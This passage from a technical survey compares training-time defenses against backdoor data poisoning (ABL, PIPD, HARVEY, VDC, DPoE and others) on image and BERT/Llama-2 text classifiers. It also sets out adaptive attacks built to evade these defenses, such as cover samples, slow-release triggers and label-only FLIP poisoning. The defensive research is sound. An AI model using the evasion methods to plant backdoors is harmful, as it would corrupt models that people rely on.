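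By the end of the second phase, the network had a high loss on the poisons but also on some unusual clean images. Gao and colleagues separate the two using how quickly a network learns a trigger. They copy the network, train the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset with all its labels, and measure how far the loss on each image falls. In a BadNets test, the loss fell to about zero on the poisons and much less on difficult clean images.

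Suppose the loss falls from 2.6 to 0.05 on a triggered dog labelled "cat", a drop of 2.55, and from 2.5 to 2.0 on an oddly posed cat, a drop of 0.5. ASD adds the images with the smallest drops to the trusted set, so it adds the cat but not the triggered dog. It then discards the copy, because the copy has learned the backdoor. This step would be less useful against a weak trigger that the copy couldn't learn in one epoch.

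Gao and colleagues report that ASD did better than earlier defenses against six attacks. ASD depends on its starting images being clean, but it uses only a hundred of them on CIFAR-10. In most dirty-label attacks, a person could check these quickly, since a truck labelled "deer" is easy to spot.

### VDC: ask an outside model about the picture

A defender can also keep the poisoned labels from influencing the check by using a model that someone else trained on other data. VDC, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, uses two such models. A language model writes questions that fit each label, and a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, answers them for each picture with that label. For the label "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed to fly. If the picture shows a truck with the trigger added, the answer should be no.

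For each CIFAR-10 image, VDC uses two general questions, such as a request to describe the image, and four about the label. It deletes the image if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. VDC never trains on the suspect dataset, so it cannot learn the trigger.

With 9% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, VDC missed between two and seven of the 4,500 poisons in each of six attacks and wrongly flagged 2.75% of the clean images. After the flagged images were deleted and the model was retrained, the attack success rate averaged 1.6%, and clean accuracy was about the same as without filtering. VDC did almost as well with a tenth as many poisons, since it judges each image separately.

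VDC is limited by the outside model's knowledge of the classes. On a set of ten dog breeds, it still found 98.7% of the poisons but wrongly flagged 4.1% of the clean images. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of those images the label of the next breed on the list, VDC found 92.0% of the errors, compared with 99.6% in the same test on CIFAR-10. Specialised images, such as medical scans, could be even harder.

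*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) does something similar with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defense flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability, which is equivalent to a high cross-entropy loss on that label. High loss suggests a wrong label here because CLIP was not trained on the dataset's labels.

### SAGE: compare with verified examples

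Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also start from verified examples, but theirs include known poisons. In the default setting, an expert has confirmed two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, computes features for them and for every other image. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned as

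g_i = Σ e^(τ·sim(i, j)) · g_j / Σ e^(τ·sim(i, j)),

where both sums run over the verified images j, sim is the similarity between two feature vectors, and g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The constant τ determines how much more the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

An image that is equally similar to all 22 images, two poisons and twenty clean ones, gets a score of 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, each poison must count ten times as much as the average clean image. In tests on three other poisoning attacks, SAGE mistakenly deleted about 200 clean images when the clean examples were spread evenly over the classes, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were an uneven sample.

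Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on poisons with correct labels. It lowered the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. These results don't show how SAGE would perform against dirty-label attacks, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Its formula doesn't use the class label of the image it is scoring, so SAGE can't detect that a picture of a dog is labelled "cat". All the poisons in the tests also came from one class, whereas a dirty-label attacker can use pictures from nine classes, so two verified poisons might look nothing like most of the others.

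### What the defender has to supply

All these defenses protect the judgement from the poisoned labels to some degree, but their requirements differ. The last column describes the published CIFAR-10 tests.

| Defense | What the defender needs | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dey and Islam's checks | A public image model that suits the data | One pass through the model, about 8% of the time of a training run |
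| Wang and colleagues | Features that group images by subject and ignore the trigger | 1,000 epochs of SimCLR |
| DBD | The same, plus a poisoning rate low enough for the trusted half to be nearly clean | 100 epochs of SimCLR, 10 for the final layers, 190 of semi-supervised training |
| ASD | Ten clean images per class | 120 epochs of semi-supervised training, with an extra epoch on a copy for each late selection |
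| VDC | A multimodal model that recognises the classes | Six questions per image, or 300,000 answers |
| SAGE | Verified clean and poisoned images, and a separate labelled dataset | 30 minutes to train the feature network, 4 minutes to check the data |

Using DINOv2's pretrained features takes the least compute, but it requires that those features separate the classes. On CIFAR-10 they do, and a neighbour vote classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the features may not separate the classes in satellite images or industrial inspection. A defender can train SimCLR on the suspect images instead, which avoids this problem but takes longer and exposes the feature network to the trigger. The attacker could then look for a trigger that survives SimCLR's random alterations.

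### Deleting or relabelling

Wang and colleagues also showed why relabelling poisons can be better than deleting them. They tested each step separately against 1,000 BadNets poisons.

| Treatment of the rejected images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| Delete all of them | 68.9% | 91.9% |
| Relabel the confident ones, keep the rest unchanged | 79.8% | 94.1% |
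| Relabel the confident ones, delete the rest | 4.2% | 92.4% |

Deletion left only 32 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Every remaining image with the trigger had the target label, so the trigger still predicted that label perfectly.

A relabelled poison weakens that clue, because a dog image with the trigger and the label "dog" acts as a cover sample. Suppose the defender relabels a fifth of the 968 rejected poisons, or 194, and deletes the rest. The trigger then appears with the target label 32 times out of 226, or 14% of the time. If the defender keeps the rest unchanged, that rises to 806 times out of 1,000. The fifth is a guess, but the calculation shows why neither relabelling nor deletion worked well alone.

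A new label doesn't have to be right to counter the backdoor. Relabelling a dog image that has the trigger as "horse" lowers clean accuracy slightly, but it still contradicts the attacker's rule. The harmful mistake is to give a triggered image the target label again, which is likely if the predictions come from a network that has learned the trigger. That would explain why bootstrapping alone had almost no effect on backdoors.

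DBD and ASD also relabel, though less explicitly. They discard the labels of suspect examples but keep the images, and train on the network's own predictions for them. The network can therefore still learn from a dog image containing the trigger that the trigger is irrelevant. VDC only deletes suspect examples, which is enough because it misses so few poisoned ones.

Relabelling helps less against FLIP, because correcting a label removes a false example but can't train the network to ignore a pattern that is absent from the training data. Dey and Islam tested only deletion and suggest relabelling as a next step.

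## Does it work better to isolate the examples with the lowest loss?

Isolating the lowest-loss examples works better than discarding the highest-loss ones when the network learns the trigger quickly. But the ordinary training loss doesn't rank examples accurately enough, so the defender has to change the training to keep the loss on clean examples higher. The defender also has to do more with the isolated examples than delete them.

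### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues built Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) on their finding that poisons usually reach a low loss first. For the first 20 epochs, ABL replaces the usual loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where the sign is +1 if ℓ is above γ and −1 if it is below, and γ = 0.5. While an example's loss is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it again. A cross-entropy loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 0.61, so typical clean images hover around that level.

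The same rule applies to the poisons, but their loss falls so fast that they end up well below the floor. They may stay there partly because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient with respect to the network's output for the labelled class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. This is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01, so a poison with a loss of 0.01 is pushed back up about 40 times more weakly than an example with a loss of 0.5.

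The rest of the training has three steps:

1. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
2. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
3. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%.

The minus sign in step 3 turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the isolated images, so training raises their loss. By then the network has learned the backdoor thoroughly, because most of the poisons were never isolated. But all the poisons depend on the same link between the trigger and the target class. If raising the loss on 500 of them breaks that link, the other 4,500 lose their effect too.

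### Raw loss is not enough

In the BadNets test described earlier, Li and colleagues trained without the floor (γ = 0), and only 26% of the lowest-loss CIFAR-10 images were poisons. Gradient ascent on that set would mostly raise the loss on clean images. With γ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, every isolated image was a poison, and the same was true on the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset. Higher floors widened the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images but made training less stable.

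The floor helps because it keeps the loss on clean images from falling as low as the loss on poisoned ones. Flooding, an older technique against overfitting that also stops the loss from falling below a set level, worked nearly as well. Label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions by training on softened labels, did much worse against three of the four attacks Li and colleagues tested it on. They also tried activation clustering and spectral signatures, which isolated the BadNets and Trojan poisons accurately but did poorly on four attacks whose triggers cover the whole image.

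### How well ABL removes the backdoor

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, ABL reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.73% to 7.69%. The rate after ABL was 3.04% for BadNets and 16.23% for the blended attack. It was highest, at 29.81%, for an attack whose trigger combines ordinary image features. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are difficult for ABL because clean images can contain similar patterns.

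Average clean accuracy with ABL was 84.76%, slightly above the 83.55% of the undefended networks. The comparison favours ABL because ABL used augmentation during the 60 ordinary epochs, while the undefended networks trained without it.

ABL always isolated 1% of the data, whatever the poisoning rate. The attack success rates, in percent, show how far that small sample goes:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blended | Dynamic |
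| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.01 | 3.16 | 8.58 | 13.36 |
| 10% | 3.04 | 3.81 | 16.23 | 18.46 |
| 50% | 4.98 | 16.11 | 27.28 | 25.74 |
| 70% | 5.02 | 29.29 | 62.28 | 69.36 |

At a 70% poisoning rate, ABL still stopped BadNets but failed against the blended and Dynamic attacks. The Trojan attack succeeded almost a third of the time. Li and colleagues say that nobody should train on such a dataset anyway.

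### Ascent, relabelling or retraining

A defender could also use a simpler method than gradient ascent on the isolated images. Li and colleagues compared several options against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, first isolating 20% of the data and then 1%. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Treatment | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the isolated images random labels | 75.12 | 99.92 |
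| Shuffle the labels among the isolated images | 30.23 | 99.98 |
| Self-learning: relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 21.26 | 100 |
| Delete them and retrain from scratch | 11.21 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent (ABL) | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The ABL figure is identical in both columns and matches the main result with 1% isolated, so the first column probably doesn't compare ABL on equal terms. In a separate test, isolating more images lowered the attack success rate further but reduced clean accuracy.

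In the second column, every method except ascent failed. Deleting 500 of 5,000 poisons only lowers the poisoning rate from 10% to 9.1%, and a network retrained on the remaining data learns the backdoor again. Self-learning fails because the network that supplies the new labels has trained on the remaining 4,500 poisons. If the isolation is perfect, shuffling the labels changes nothing, because all 500 images have the target label.

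Isolating a small sample of low-loss examples is therefore a poor way to filter the data. It is useful because it gives the defender reliable examples of the trigger, which the network can then unlearn.

### Re-tests of ABL

Researchers who proposed later methods have re-tested ABL, with very different results. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) found in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* that ABL stopped all nine of their attacks on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it for their own defense, HARVEY, and again in a second paper, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), where they averaged five runs with different random seeds. The table shows attack success rates against ABL on CIFAR-10, in percent.

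| Paper that introduced | Network | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABL | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 3.04 | 16.23 | – |
| PIPD | ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| HARVEY | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 4.46 | 10.27 | 4.14 |
| HARVEY | ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.37 | 6.59 | 55.81 |
| Cumulative-entropy coresets | ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.36 | 34.98 | 59.99 |

Variation between runs helps explain the disagreement. In the last row, the standard deviation across the five runs was 38 percentage points for the blended attack and 49 for WaNet, so ABL must have stopped WaNet in some runs and failed almost completely in others, and a single run could show either result. Only the BadNets result is consistent across all the tests.

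### PIPD: isolate in several rounds

Chen, Wu and Zhou's method, PIPD (Progressive Isolation of Poisoned Data), uses ABL's loss only to choose two starting groups. The 1% of images with the lowest loss are the suspected poisons, and the 20% with the highest loss are presumed free of triggers. PIPD then compares the two groups inside the network, where each layer has many channels that respond to different patterns. For every channel, it calculates

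d = (highest value on the suspected poisons) − (mean + 3 standard deviations on the presumed clean images).

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the presumed clean images, which puts the upper limit at 1.0. If one of the suspected poisons produces a value of 6.0, then d = 5.0, and the channel probably responds to the trigger. Each round works as follows:

1. Select the channels with the largest d in each layer.
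2. Add up every image's values in those channels.
3. Divide the images into a group with high totals and a group with low totals.
4. Add the low group to the presumed clean images and recalculate d.

Because d uses the highest value in the suspected group, clean images in that group do little harm. When Chen, Wu and Zhou filled 80% of the group with random clean images, PIPD still found at least 99.7% of the poisons in each of five attacks. The loss ranking therefore may not need to be very precise, although the clean images it selects by mistake would be unusually easy ones rather than random ones.

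Running more rounds matters much more. In a test with 20% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate after one round was 99.81% for BadNets and 98.73% for the blended attack. Two rounds reduced it to 0.54% for BadNets but only to 50.46% for the blended attack, which took a third round to fall to 0.72%. Chen, Wu and Zhou mainly blame the early failures on clean images flagged by mistake. Those mistakes alone would mostly reduce clean accuracy, though, so the first round probably missed many poisoned images as well.

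PIPD also changes the unlearning by raising the loss on an isolated image only while the network still assigns it the target label. ABL keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which damages clean accuracy without any further benefit.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, PIPD found an average of 99.95% of the poisoned images across seven attacks and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean images, or about 30. ABL's isolation found 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%, or about 500. With PIPD, the attack success rate averaged 0.43% over nine attacks, and clean accuracy was 94.50%. These figures come from PIPD's inventors, and neither of Zhao and Wressnegger's comparisons includes PIPD.

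### HARVEY: learn the backdoor on purpose

PIPD and ABL search for poisoned images using a network that is also learning the real task. HARVEY trains a separate network to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else. That network's loss then shows which images depend on the trigger.

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs and treat the half with the lowest loss as suspected poisons.
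2. Train a new reference network on the suspected half, then raise its loss on the other half for one epoch. Use it to divide the dataset again, and repeat with the half of the suspects that have the lowest loss.
3. Use the reference network from the first round to rescue good images from the suspects.
4. Delete the remaining suspects and train the final network from scratch.

The third step is necessary because the last reference network predicts the target class so readily that it also has a low loss on clean images from that class. The first reference network still performs the real task well enough to distinguish these images from poisons.

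Zhao and Wressnegger attribute part of HARVEY's success to its loss, the reverse cross-entropy, which is the 1 − p term from DBD's symmetric cross-entropy. They found that it separated poisons better than ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p. But both losses fall as p rises, so for a given network they rank the images in the same order. The difference must come from the cutoff. HARVEY divides the images at half the maximum loss, or p = 0.5. The comparison used a cutoff of 5.0 for ordinary cross-entropy, so an image counted as clean only if the backdoored network gave its label a probability below 0.7%. Many good images had higher probabilities and were excluded, and clean accuracy in the WaNet experiment fell from 93.56% to 84.07%. Ordinary cross-entropy with a cutoff of 0.69 would divide the images the same way as HARVEY's loss.

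HARVEY kept the attack success rate below 2% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, with both networks in the table above, but it removed many good images in the process. With BadNets on ResNet-18, it found all 5,000 poisons, but only 55.69% of the images it flagged were poisons, so it also deleted nearly 4,000 good ones. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.80% to 93.34%.

The second paper tests more attacks, and its results are less favourable. With HARVEY, the attack success rate averaged 39.63% for a trigger made of low-frequency patterns, again with huge variation between runs, and 75.42% for Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to make poisons harder to separate. The same two researchers ran these tests, so they aren't an independent check. The researchers' only obvious reason to make their earlier method look worse than it was would be to show the advantage of the new one.

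### Coresets: keep the uncertain examples

The new method gives up on finding every poison. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that trains a network almost as well as the whole. Zhao and Wressnegger choose the images about which the network stays uncertain for longest, on the assumption that it becomes certain about poisons quickly. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

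H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c, summed over the classes c.

With ten classes, the entropy H is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability and about 0.08 if it gives one class a probability of 0.99. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on the image's label.

After ten warm-up epochs, the method repeats three steps for 40 epochs. It trains on all the data, then trains on the more uncertain images with heavily softened labels, and then records every image's entropy. On CIFAR-10, the softened target is 0.19 for the given class and 0.09 for each of the other nine, which keeps the network uncertain about these images. The method rescales each epoch's entropies to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the epochs. It then trains a new network on only the images with the highest averages.

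The averaging matters because the uncertainty gap shrinks late in training, and a selection from a single epoch often contained many poisoned examples. The softened labels help with triggers the network learns slowly, such as WaNet's.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the method kept between 54% and 58% of the images. The attack success rate averaged 1.84% over eight attacks, and clean accuracy averaged 94.38%, compared with 94.41% for undefended training. Adaptive Blend had the highest success rate, 5.71%, and about 150 of the images kept in that case (0.54%) were poisoned. The whole process took about as long as ordinary training because the final network trained on fewer images.

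These results are better than HARVEY's in the same tests. But HARVEY also looked almost perfect in the paper that introduced it, so the new method needs testing by other groups and on other attacks.

### The cost when nobody has poisoned the data

In a clean dataset, the examples with the lowest loss are good ones that are easy for the network to learn. ABL still isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and trains the network to get them wrong. In their second paper, Zhao and Wressnegger measured the effect on three unpoisoned datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All figures are clean accuracy in percent.

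| Dataset | Ordinary training | ABL | HARVEY | Cumulative-entropy coreset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.64 | 83.42 | 93.80 | 94.77 |
| German traffic signs | 98.36 | 91.79 | 97.95 | 98.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.22 | 37.46 | 60.86 | 61.19 |

Li and colleagues report a much smaller drop in accuracy for ABL on clean CIFAR-10, from 89.12% to 88.41%, using a smaller network. The two papers' results differ too much for a defender to predict the drop on a new dataset. However, gradient ascent is the riskier choice if an attack is unlikely, because it trains the model against good images.

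Mistakenly deleting an easy, low-loss image usually reduces accuracy much less than mistakenly deleting a difficult, high-loss one. The coreset left out almost half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, because the network can learn the same things from other images. Small-loss selection discards the difficult images, which are harder to replace.

PIPD assumes that the defender knows the dataset contains poisons. Its clustering step always produces two groups, so on a clean dataset it would flag some good images as poisoned.

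### Ordinary errors and poisons in the same dataset

Small-loss selection keeps the examples that low-loss isolation treats as suspect. A defender who uses only one of these methods may worsen the problem the other is meant to solve.

Suppose that 50,000 images include 5,000 ordinary label errors and 500 poisons whose trigger the network learns quickly. Suppose also that ranking the images by loss works perfectly, with the poisons at the bottom and the ordinary errors at the top.

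| Images discarded | Images left | Poisons left | Ordinary errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 with the highest loss | 44,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 with the lowest loss | 49,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both | 43,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first filter raises the poisoning rate from 1.00% to 1.14%, and the second raises the share of ordinary errors from 10.0% to 10.2%. These changes are small, but the first filter removes no poisons and the second removes no ordinary errors. Anyone who has cleaned a dataset with small-loss selection still has to check the low-loss examples for poisons.

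Coresets could have a larger side effect. If all 5,000 ordinary errors were among the 55% of images that the method keeps, 18% of the coreset would have wrong labels. Selecting by entropy might prevent some of this, because the method discards images that the network classifies confidently, and the network can confidently predict "truck" for a picture labeled "deer". But training on the wrong label also makes the network's predictions less confident, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict. PIPD has a similar gap, because it counts any image without the trigger as clean, even if the label is wrong. Chen, Wu and Zhou leave label noise to future work.

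Checking both ends of the loss ranking can still miss poisons in the middle. As the toy model showed, a poison can have the same loss as a clean image even though the backdoor already works. The two checks may also need different timing, since ordinary label errors can be easiest to see after only two epochs, while ABL isolates poisons after 20. Using features learned without labels, as DBD does, largely removes this conflict because poisons then tend to have a high loss too, so one filter can catch both.

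### Denoised Product-of-Experts

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* deals with both problems in a single text classifier, without deleting any examples. Its method, Denoised Product-of-Experts (DPoE), trains two models together. A small "trigger-only" model, made from the first few layers of a language model, should learn the backdoor because it is too limited to learn much else. The main model should learn the real task.

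Let b be the small model's predicted probabilities and p the main model's. Training uses the combined prediction

softmax(ln p + β · ln b),

which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, with β setting how much the small model counts, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After training, the defender discards the small model and uses only the main one.

Consider a negative film review that contains the trigger and has the wrong label "positive". The main model understands the review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.1. On its own it would have a loss of 2.30, and training would push it strongly towards the wrong label. Now suppose the small model has learned the trigger and gives "positive" a probability of 0.99. With β = 1, the combined probability is

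(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92,

so the loss is only 0.09. The push on the main model, proportional to 1 minus the probability of the given label, falls from 0.90 to 0.08. The small model has made the poison an easy example, which leaves the main model little reason to learn the trigger.

Some pressure towards the wrong label remains, and DPoE adds a label-noise method to resist it. The paper tries four:

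- R-Drop runs each text through the model twice with different units switched off at random, and penalises differences between the two predictions.
- Label smoothing trains on softened labels.
- Symmetric cross-entropy is the loss that DBD also uses.
- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the small model predicts with high confidence.

Reweighting also targets low-loss examples, since it downweights those that the small model fits most easily. The other three address wrong labels in general, including any that were in the dataset before the attack.

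The hardest test poisoned 20% of the training texts with a mixture of rare words, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure. The models were versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification. SST-2 contains film reviews, OffensEval contains tweets that may be offensive, and AG News contains news articles. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in percent.

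| Training | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data, no defense | 96.84 / 89.62 | 98.86 / 81.02 | 99.89 / 94.13 |
| Clean data | 20.61 / 91.16 | 4.90 / 83.47 | 2.05 / 94.49 |
| Two models, no label-noise method | 28.35 / 89.68 | 6.37 / 81.49 | 9.67 / 89.79 |
| Two models with R-Drop | 12.65 / 89.73 | 5.88 / 83.70 | 10.07 / 90.75 |
| Two models with label smoothing | 18.97 / 90.77 | 10.62 / 84.05 | 4.94 / 93.21 |

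The second row shows how often a model without a backdoor makes the mistake the attacker wants. Most of the protection comes from the two-model design. The label-noise methods raised clean accuracy in every case shown, but they didn't always lower the attack success rate. Symmetric cross-entropy doubled it on AG News, to 19.30%. No method was best in every case.

The defender has to choose among them and set β without any clean data. To make these choices, DPoE treats texts as probable poisons when the small model is highly confident on them and the main model isn't. With a good setting, the main model should have low accuracy on the given labels of these texts and high accuracy on texts where it is highly confident and the small model isn't.

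On OffensEval, some versions of DPoE were more accurate on clean texts than a model trained on unpoisoned data. The paper suggests that the original dataset contained label errors and that the label-noise methods reduced their effect. That would be a benefit of treating both ends of the loss range, but the experiments don't measure the original errors separately. The improvement could also come from ordinary regularisation, since R-Drop and label smoothing often help on clean data.

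The paper also fine-tunes Llama-2-7B, a larger language model from 2023, using DPoE with R-Drop. Against the three triggers and their mixture, attack success rates fell from 93.62–99.84% to 0–8.89% on OffensEval, and from above 91% to 7.32–19.54% on SST-2. Clean accuracy was 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points lower than without the defense. These tests still used a classification task, with one label per text. According to the paper, models that generate text would probably need a substantially adapted version of the method.

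## Which of these defenses hold when the attacker knows them?

Few of these defenses have been tested against poisons designed to defeat them. Most results so far come from standard attacks, and a defense may stop BadNets only because BadNets happens to fit its assumptions. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and chooses the trigger, the labels and the number of poisons to evade it. This attacker still only contributes data and can't interfere with training.

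A real adaptive test uses a new attack built around the weak point of a particular defense. Gao and colleagues tested ASD this way, Guo and colleagues tested a defense of their own, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports such a test of its side branch. In all three cases, the people who designed the defense also designed the attack, so they had little incentive to find one that worked.

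Most other evidence comes from re-tests, in which researchers try an existing attack that was designed for another purpose but breaks one of the defense's assumptions. An attacker who knows about the defense could reuse any attack that defeats it, but a defense that survives a re-test might still fail against an attack built to defeat it.

### Changing the number of poisons

An attacker can most easily change the number of poisons. Small-loss selection relies on the network learning the poisons late, but more poisons or a stronger trigger can make it learn them early. Trimmed loss stopped an attack that used 250 poisoned images with a small mark, while self-paced learning failed at every CIFAR-10 poisoning rate tested, from 15% up. Either change requires no new technique and doesn't lower the attack success rate. The attacker is limited only by how much data they can contribute and how visible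 the trigger can be.

Low-loss isolation has the opposite weakness and fails when there are too few poisons. Guo and colleagues re-tested several defenses with a 6×6 patch on CIFAR-10, first with 5% of the images poisoned and then with 0.3%, or 150 images. ABL's detection rate fell from 95% to 2%, and PIPD's from 95% to zero. ASD flagged every poison at the higher poisoning rate but only 12% at the lower one. It flagged about half of the clean images in both cases, so at the lower rate it was much more likely to flag a clean image than a poison.

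Without a defense, lowering the poisoning rate reduced the patch's success rate only from 100% to 99%.

### Cover samples

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) targeted defenses such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, which rely on poisons forming a separate group in the network's internal representation. They used cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to combine the trigger with other details of the image, so the poisons stand apart less clearly.

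The toy model shows why cover samples also affect the loss. Suppose there are ρ poisons and κ cover samples, made from similar pictures. The poisons push the trigger's margin b up and the cover samples push it down. The two forces balance when

b − a = ln(ρ/κ),

where a is the margin that the picture itself adds for its true class. The loss on the poisons is then ln(1 + κ/ρ). With two poisons for every cover sample, it settles at about 0.41, while the loss on clean images keeps falling as a grows. At a = 4, the clean loss is only 0.02. The poisons thus have a high loss again, unless the network memorises them one by one.

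Guo and colleagues observed this effect with Adaptive Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues that combines cover samples with a blended trigger. After ten epochs, the poisons tended to have a higher loss than the clean images. The next table gives the percentage of poisons that each defense flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images it flagged by mistake.

| Defense | Adaptive Blend, 5% poisoned | Adaptive Blend, 0.3% poisoned |
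| --- | --- | --- |
| ABL | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| PIPD | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| ASD | 39 / 51 | 33 / 50 |
| DBD | 97 / 47 | 100 / 50 |

ABL and PIPD found none of the poisons because they start from the examples with the lowest loss. The PIPD paper reported that PIPD stopped Adaptive Blend, but according to Guo and colleagues, it does so only if the dataset contains no cover samples.

ASD's failure is harder to explain, since it mostly treats low-loss examples as clean and should therefore reject these poisons. The likely cause is its last phase, which is meant to recover difficult clean images but would also let in poisons that the network learns slowly.

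DBD uses features learned without labels, so it doesn't depend on how quickly the network learns the trigger. It flagged nearly all the poisoned examples, but it always flags half of the dataset.

In a re-test at a 5% poisoning rate, Zhao and Wressnegger found that Adaptive Blend succeeded 62% of the time against ABL and 6% against DBD. Like ABL, HARVEY failed, as described earlier, while their coreset method held. On Tiny-ImageNet, Adaptive Blend succeeded 99% of the time against DBD, but so did BadNets, which doesn't use cover samples, so cover samples don't explain that failure.

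### What cover samples cost the attacker

Cover samples hide the backdoor but also weaken it. With equal numbers of poisons and cover samples, the toy network assigns equal probability to the true class and the target class when the trigger is present. Qi and colleagues compensate by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. In the example with a = 4 and two poisons per cover sample, b settles at 4.69. A trigger 1.5 times as strong would raise it to 7.04, and the network would then assign the target class a probability of 0.95.

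In tests by Guo and colleagues, Adaptive Blend succeeded 82% of the time without a defense at the 5% poisoning rate and 51% at 0.3%. The plain patch succeeded at least 99% of the time at both rates. The two attacks use different triggers, so cover samples may not explain the whole difference. Zhao and Wressnegger report success rates of at least 95% for all their attacks without a defense, including Adaptive Blend at 5%. Cover samples therefore seem to weaken the attack only modestly at that rate, but may weaken it much more when poisons are scarce.

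### Poisons designed to be learned slowly

An attacker can also try to design the trigger so that the network learns it more slowly. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes a general strategy called "slow release", in which each poisoned image carries only part of the trigger and the attacker uses the whole trigger after training. No single poison depends heavily on the trigger, but the network eventually learns enough of the parts to respond to all of them together. This breaks the assumption that a backdoor works only if its poisons have unusually low loss early in training.

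Two defenses that rely on the model learning poisons quickly still worked in adaptive tests of this kind. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports an attack that adjusted the trigger so that the model would learn the poisons more slowly and the side branch would be less likely to absorb the backdoor. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0%.

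ASD's last phase depends on how far the loss falls when a copy of the network trains for one epoch. Gao and colleagues therefore optimised a trigger to make that drop similar for poisoned and clean images. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without ASD and 1.4% of the time with it, and clean accuracy with ASD was 93.6%.

These results are encouraging, but they show only that two attempts failed. The success rates without a defense show that the networks eventually learned the triggers, but not whether they learned them slowly. Gao and colleagues optimised their trigger on a network trained on clean data, which may respond to it differently from a network partway through ASD's training. Adaptive Blend, which wasn't designed to defeat ASD, did much better against it in the re-test by Guo and colleagues. That re-test added to the trusted set more slowly than the original ASD, which may have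 contributed to ASD's failure, but the contrast suggests that Gao and colleagues' attack wasn't the strongest available.

A small-loss filter should do well against poisons that the network learns slowly, since they resemble ordinary label errors for longer. The defender would still have to measure the loss before the network learns the trigger.

### FLIP: wrong labels and nothing else

FLIP violates a different assumption, that the training images contain the trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) consider an attacker who supplies only labels, such as a group of dishonest annotators. The attacker first trains a network with an ordinary backdoor, then searches for label changes on clean images that would push another network's parameters in the same direction.

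FLIP is the attack closest to ordinary label noise, but random label errors don't have the same effect. The table compares FLIP with relabelling randomly chosen trucks as the target class, on CIFAR-10 with a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate on trucks, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Labels changed | FLIP | Random trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 87.2 / 91.7 | 7.7 / 91.7 |
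| 1,000 | 99.4 / 90.7 | 16.2 / 91.0 |
| 1,500 | 99.8 / 89.9 | 23.0 / 90.0 |
| 5,000 | – | 94.9 / 83.0 |

CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks. If all of them have the wrong label, the network will misclassify trucks with or without the trigger, so the last figure for random changes isn't evidence of a successful backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by about a tenth, as it would if the network could no longer recognize one of the ten classes. FLIP works with a fifth as many changes because it selects labels whose combined effect on training imitates a trigger.

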